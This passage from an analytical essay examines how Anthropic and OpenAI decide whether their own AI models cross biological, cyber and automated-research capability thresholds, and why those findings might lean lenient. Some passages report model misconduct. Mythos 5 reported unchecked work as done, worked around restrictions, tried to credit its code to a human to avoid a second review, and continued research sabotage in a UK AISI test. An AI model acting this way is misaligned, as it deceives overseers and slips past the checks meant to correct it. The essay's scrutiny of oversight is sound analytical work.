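The strongest evidence of a threshold crossing came from a crop-protection exercise. Six teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

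Six teams are too few to settle much. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Mythos 5 may have made specialists unnecessary, or specialists may have kept a modest advantage that chance hid. Since every team used the model, the exercise doesn't show how the non-specialists would have done without it.

However, experts reported that the model rarely produced original ideas, favoured complicated designs and presented over-optimistic plans. It sometimes carried out flawed requests after noticing the flaws. When five teams used it to construct catastrophic biological scenarios, every plan had critical gaps.

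This evidence could support either verdict, so the verdict depended on how Anthropic weighed it. Anthropic gave impressive test results less weight because, it said, getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and repeated attempts. That reasoning applies well to an amateur, but CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, which could supply the expertise. Anthropic also expected that better prompting and software could remove some of the model's weaknesses, such as invented citations.

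The standard of proof also mattered. Anthropic could not build the biological designs to test whether they worked, and it listed this among the limitations that counted against concluding that the threshold had been crossed. The General Court did the opposite with Zalando, counting every user the company could not exclude. Anthropic also resolves doubt in favor of a crossing for CB-1. It treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because, it wrote, it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold.

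The wording of CB-2 also helped keep Mythos 5 below the threshold. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon, but a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for the experts. A model could therefore make existing weapons programmes considerably more dangerous without crossing it.

Anthropic published the evidence on both sides, so readers can disagree with its conclusion. Its later findings have been similar. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as over CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

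### Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The automated research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that plausibly comes from automating research. Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the pace. Suppose that in a normal year, more computation and better methods together improve models as much as a ninefold increase in computation would. At double the pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity alone does not count, because progress also depends on other things, such as how many chips the company has.

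Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos 5 can't replace its researchers is the experience of its own staff. The company examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version and found 41 in which the model stated a guess as fact, 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and 9 in which it worked around a restriction. In one case the model tried to attribute its code to a human to avoid a second review. These are convincing examples of unreliable work, but Anthropic used Claude to find them and gave no comparable error rates for its engineers. The replacement test is also so demanding that a model that could do the work of most of the staff would not meet it.

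The evidence on the pace of progress is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic combines many test results into one capability score, which was 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 158.9 for Mythos Preview, a model from April. Both scores were above the long-run trend by a similar amount, which Anthropic interprets as a single jump followed by normal progress. But that interpretation rests on two models released about two months apart, and their margins of error overlap (157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview), so an acceleration in its early stages could look much the same.

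Anthropic also has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It says the speedup is well short of a sustained doubling, but it has published only some of the measures, citing competition. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. Both claims can be true because writing code is only part of research, but the code figure shows why the unpublished measures matter.

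### Declaring a crossing as a precaution

OpenAI has several times treated a model as crossing a capability threshold when it was unsure whether the model did. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

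In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it two days later.

These declarations are evidence against the prediction that developers will always find their models to be below the threshold. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the company gave up by making each declaration. A company that has already built the safeguards for High gives up little by applying them to one more model, whereas OpenAI gave up a lot when it paused work on Astra, a flagship model. Neither kind of case shows what a company would do if a declaration meant cancelling a product.

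Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can also help sales. A developer that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that it is good at computer security, and OpenAI presented Astra as the state of the art in that field when it launched. Cannabis growers likewise had a commercial reason for their product to be above 20 percent THC. But OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests, which reduces what OpenAI can sell. Because a declaration can both help and hurt sales, a developer may lean towards a positive finding at one threshold and a negative finding at another.

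Anthropic wrote that it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the safeguards in place, because the answer then matters less to its assessment of risk. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but when developers often apply safeguards as a precaution, the public learns less about what the models can do.

### What Anthropic gives up by crossing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to stop. The company dropped this promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers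 with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-2, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security that can resist most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it has a model over the automated research threshold and either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor about to have one can make a strong case for safety.

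A simple model helps to show how this changes the incentive. A developer gains from a wrongly lenient finding if

C > q × L

where C is the cost of crossing the threshold, q the chance that somebody later exposes the finding, and L the loss if that happens. Replacing a possible pause with a modest extension of safeguards lowers C, so Anthropic has less reason to lean towards a negative finding on CB-2 than it had in 2025. The same change means that a correct finding of a crossing now gives the public less protection.

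Crossing still has some cost, because Anthropic has promised to discuss in its risk reports whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Its findings for Mythos 5 line up with whether it expects to meet them:

| Threshold | Anthropic's finding for Mythos 5 | Does it expect to meet its recommendation for the industry? |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Treated as crossed | Yes, without a guarantee |
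| High-stakes misalignment | Crossed | Yes, without a guarantee |
| CB-2 | Not crossed | It makes no such statement |
| Automated research | Not crossed | It expects only to lead the industry |

If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed the CB-2 threshold, it would have had to explain how its security compared with its own recommendation. It has admitted that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unsafeguarded model. An honest assessor could still produce the same pattern in the table, because the thresholds that require the strongest safeguards are also the hardest for a model to reach, so the pattern alone is not evidence of bias.

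A developer can also stay below a threshold by making the model less dangerous. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes that model's weaker cyber and biology skills partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If so, this is a real response, like a factory cutting its emissions, and the kind the threshold should encourage.

### Four checks in place of a bunching estimate

The bunching method can't detect leniency in developers' findings about their own models. Each finding is a yes or a no with no numerical scale behind it, as with drug schedules, and Anthropic releases only a handful of models a year. Some findings also depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relied partly on the model not advancing beyond a more capable earlier one, so a mistake about the earlier model would carry over to Opus 4.8.

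Other industries suggest four checks that work with very few cases. Applying them to AI is an inference, not an established method, and none of them can prove intent.

The best evidence on German banks came from comparing estimates for the same borrower by banks with different stakes in the result. The closest equivalent for AI is an evaluation by an outsider. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested a version of Mythos 5 before release against Anthropic's automated research threshold. The model solved some of METR's 38 hardest selected software tasks, including some that no public model had solved before. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, and that its abilities were roughly in line with the existing trend.

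Anthropic correctly described METR's conclusion as consistent with its own. But Anthropic wrote that the model was well below the level of its engineers, while METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks it used were too easy. METR also relied partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. It had no independent measure of whether AI was doubling the pace of Anthropic's research.

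Anthropic and METR therefore differed only in how confident they were. That difference may reflect bias at Anthropic, but it could equally reflect METR's limited access, since Anthropic's staff had used the model every day. A fair test of a developer would give the outside assessor the internal evidence and have it record a verdict before learning the company's.

A developer's actions can show how seriously it takes a risk that it has formally found to be below a threshold. German banks, similarly, charged higher interest on loans that they had officially rated as safe. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with new filters that block advanced biology research, although it had not found that the model crossed the CB-2 threshold. It also added filters against using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, because it worried about speeding up other developers.

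Both measures suggest that Anthropic considers the model more dangerous than a finding of "not crossed" alone would imply. But unlike the banks' interest rates, the measures were public, and Anthropic openly explained its concerns about biology. The filters against AI development also have a commercial use, since they hinder competitors.

Evidence about a model accumulates after its first assessment, as it does for a loan, which eventually defaults or doesn't. In June 2026 Anthropic found that a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one was faulty, because the results depended on which processor each run used. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, the score for Mythos Preview rose from 42 to 61 times the starting speed, and the scores of six other models also rose.

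The correction doesn't seem to have changed any verdict. Claude Opus 4 came closest, rising from 3.0 to 3.95 against a benchmark of 4. But a published figure was off by about 40 percent, which shows how much a single result can mislead, and Anthropic found the error only because it repeated its own test. Regularly retesting released models with newer elicitation methods would show whether first assessments tend to be too low.

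**Changes to a threshold near a crossing.** Anthropic rewrote CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published its findings on Mythos 5.

| | Until 26 May | From 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Stand in for scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

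The change made the ability requirement harder to meet and the harm requirement easier. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors comes close to the old description of the ability, so under the old wording the finding would have depended mostly on the harm requirement. Anthropic published no judgement on whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

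Anthropic said that the new wording better matches the threat that concerns it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic presented the edit as a clarification. Anthropic was about to publish its findings on Mythos 5, so it probably already had a good idea of what the model could do when it changed the wording. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because vague wording causes few problems until a model comes close to the threshold.

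The automated research threshold has changed too. In February a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant overall progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. Its reason is that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process. This is defensible, but the threshold therefore does not cover cases where AI already does much of the work of sustaining progress.

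Anthropic publishes each version of its policy and a log of the changes, which makes this check possible. It could make the edits easier to trust by judging every model against both the old and new wording for some months after a change. If the results differed, readers would know the edit had changed the outcome.

### Where outside checking stands

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to be over the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. If Anthropic finds that a model is below the threshold, it therefore also avoids the mandatory review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case, and it approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and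 staff can report policy breaches anonymously. A third party separately checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Outside testers already contribute to individual findings, but the developer decides what their results mean. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Mythos 5 would continue sabotaging research after testers had written the first steps for it. Mythos 5 did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the model had not chosen the first steps itself. The test was artificial, but readers have only Anthropic's judgement of how much the result matters.

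In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could see the kind of evidence that METR lacked if the company shares its internal measures of research speed with them. The company would also have to let them publish any disagreement.

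On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as cannabis laboratories do.

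Legislation could make audits compulsory. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, noted that Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require yearly third-party audits of frontier AI companies. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers. Protecting evaluators would help most with models already on the market, which outsiders can test without the developer's cooperation. For a model used only internally, employees may be the only people outside management who know that a finding was wrong.
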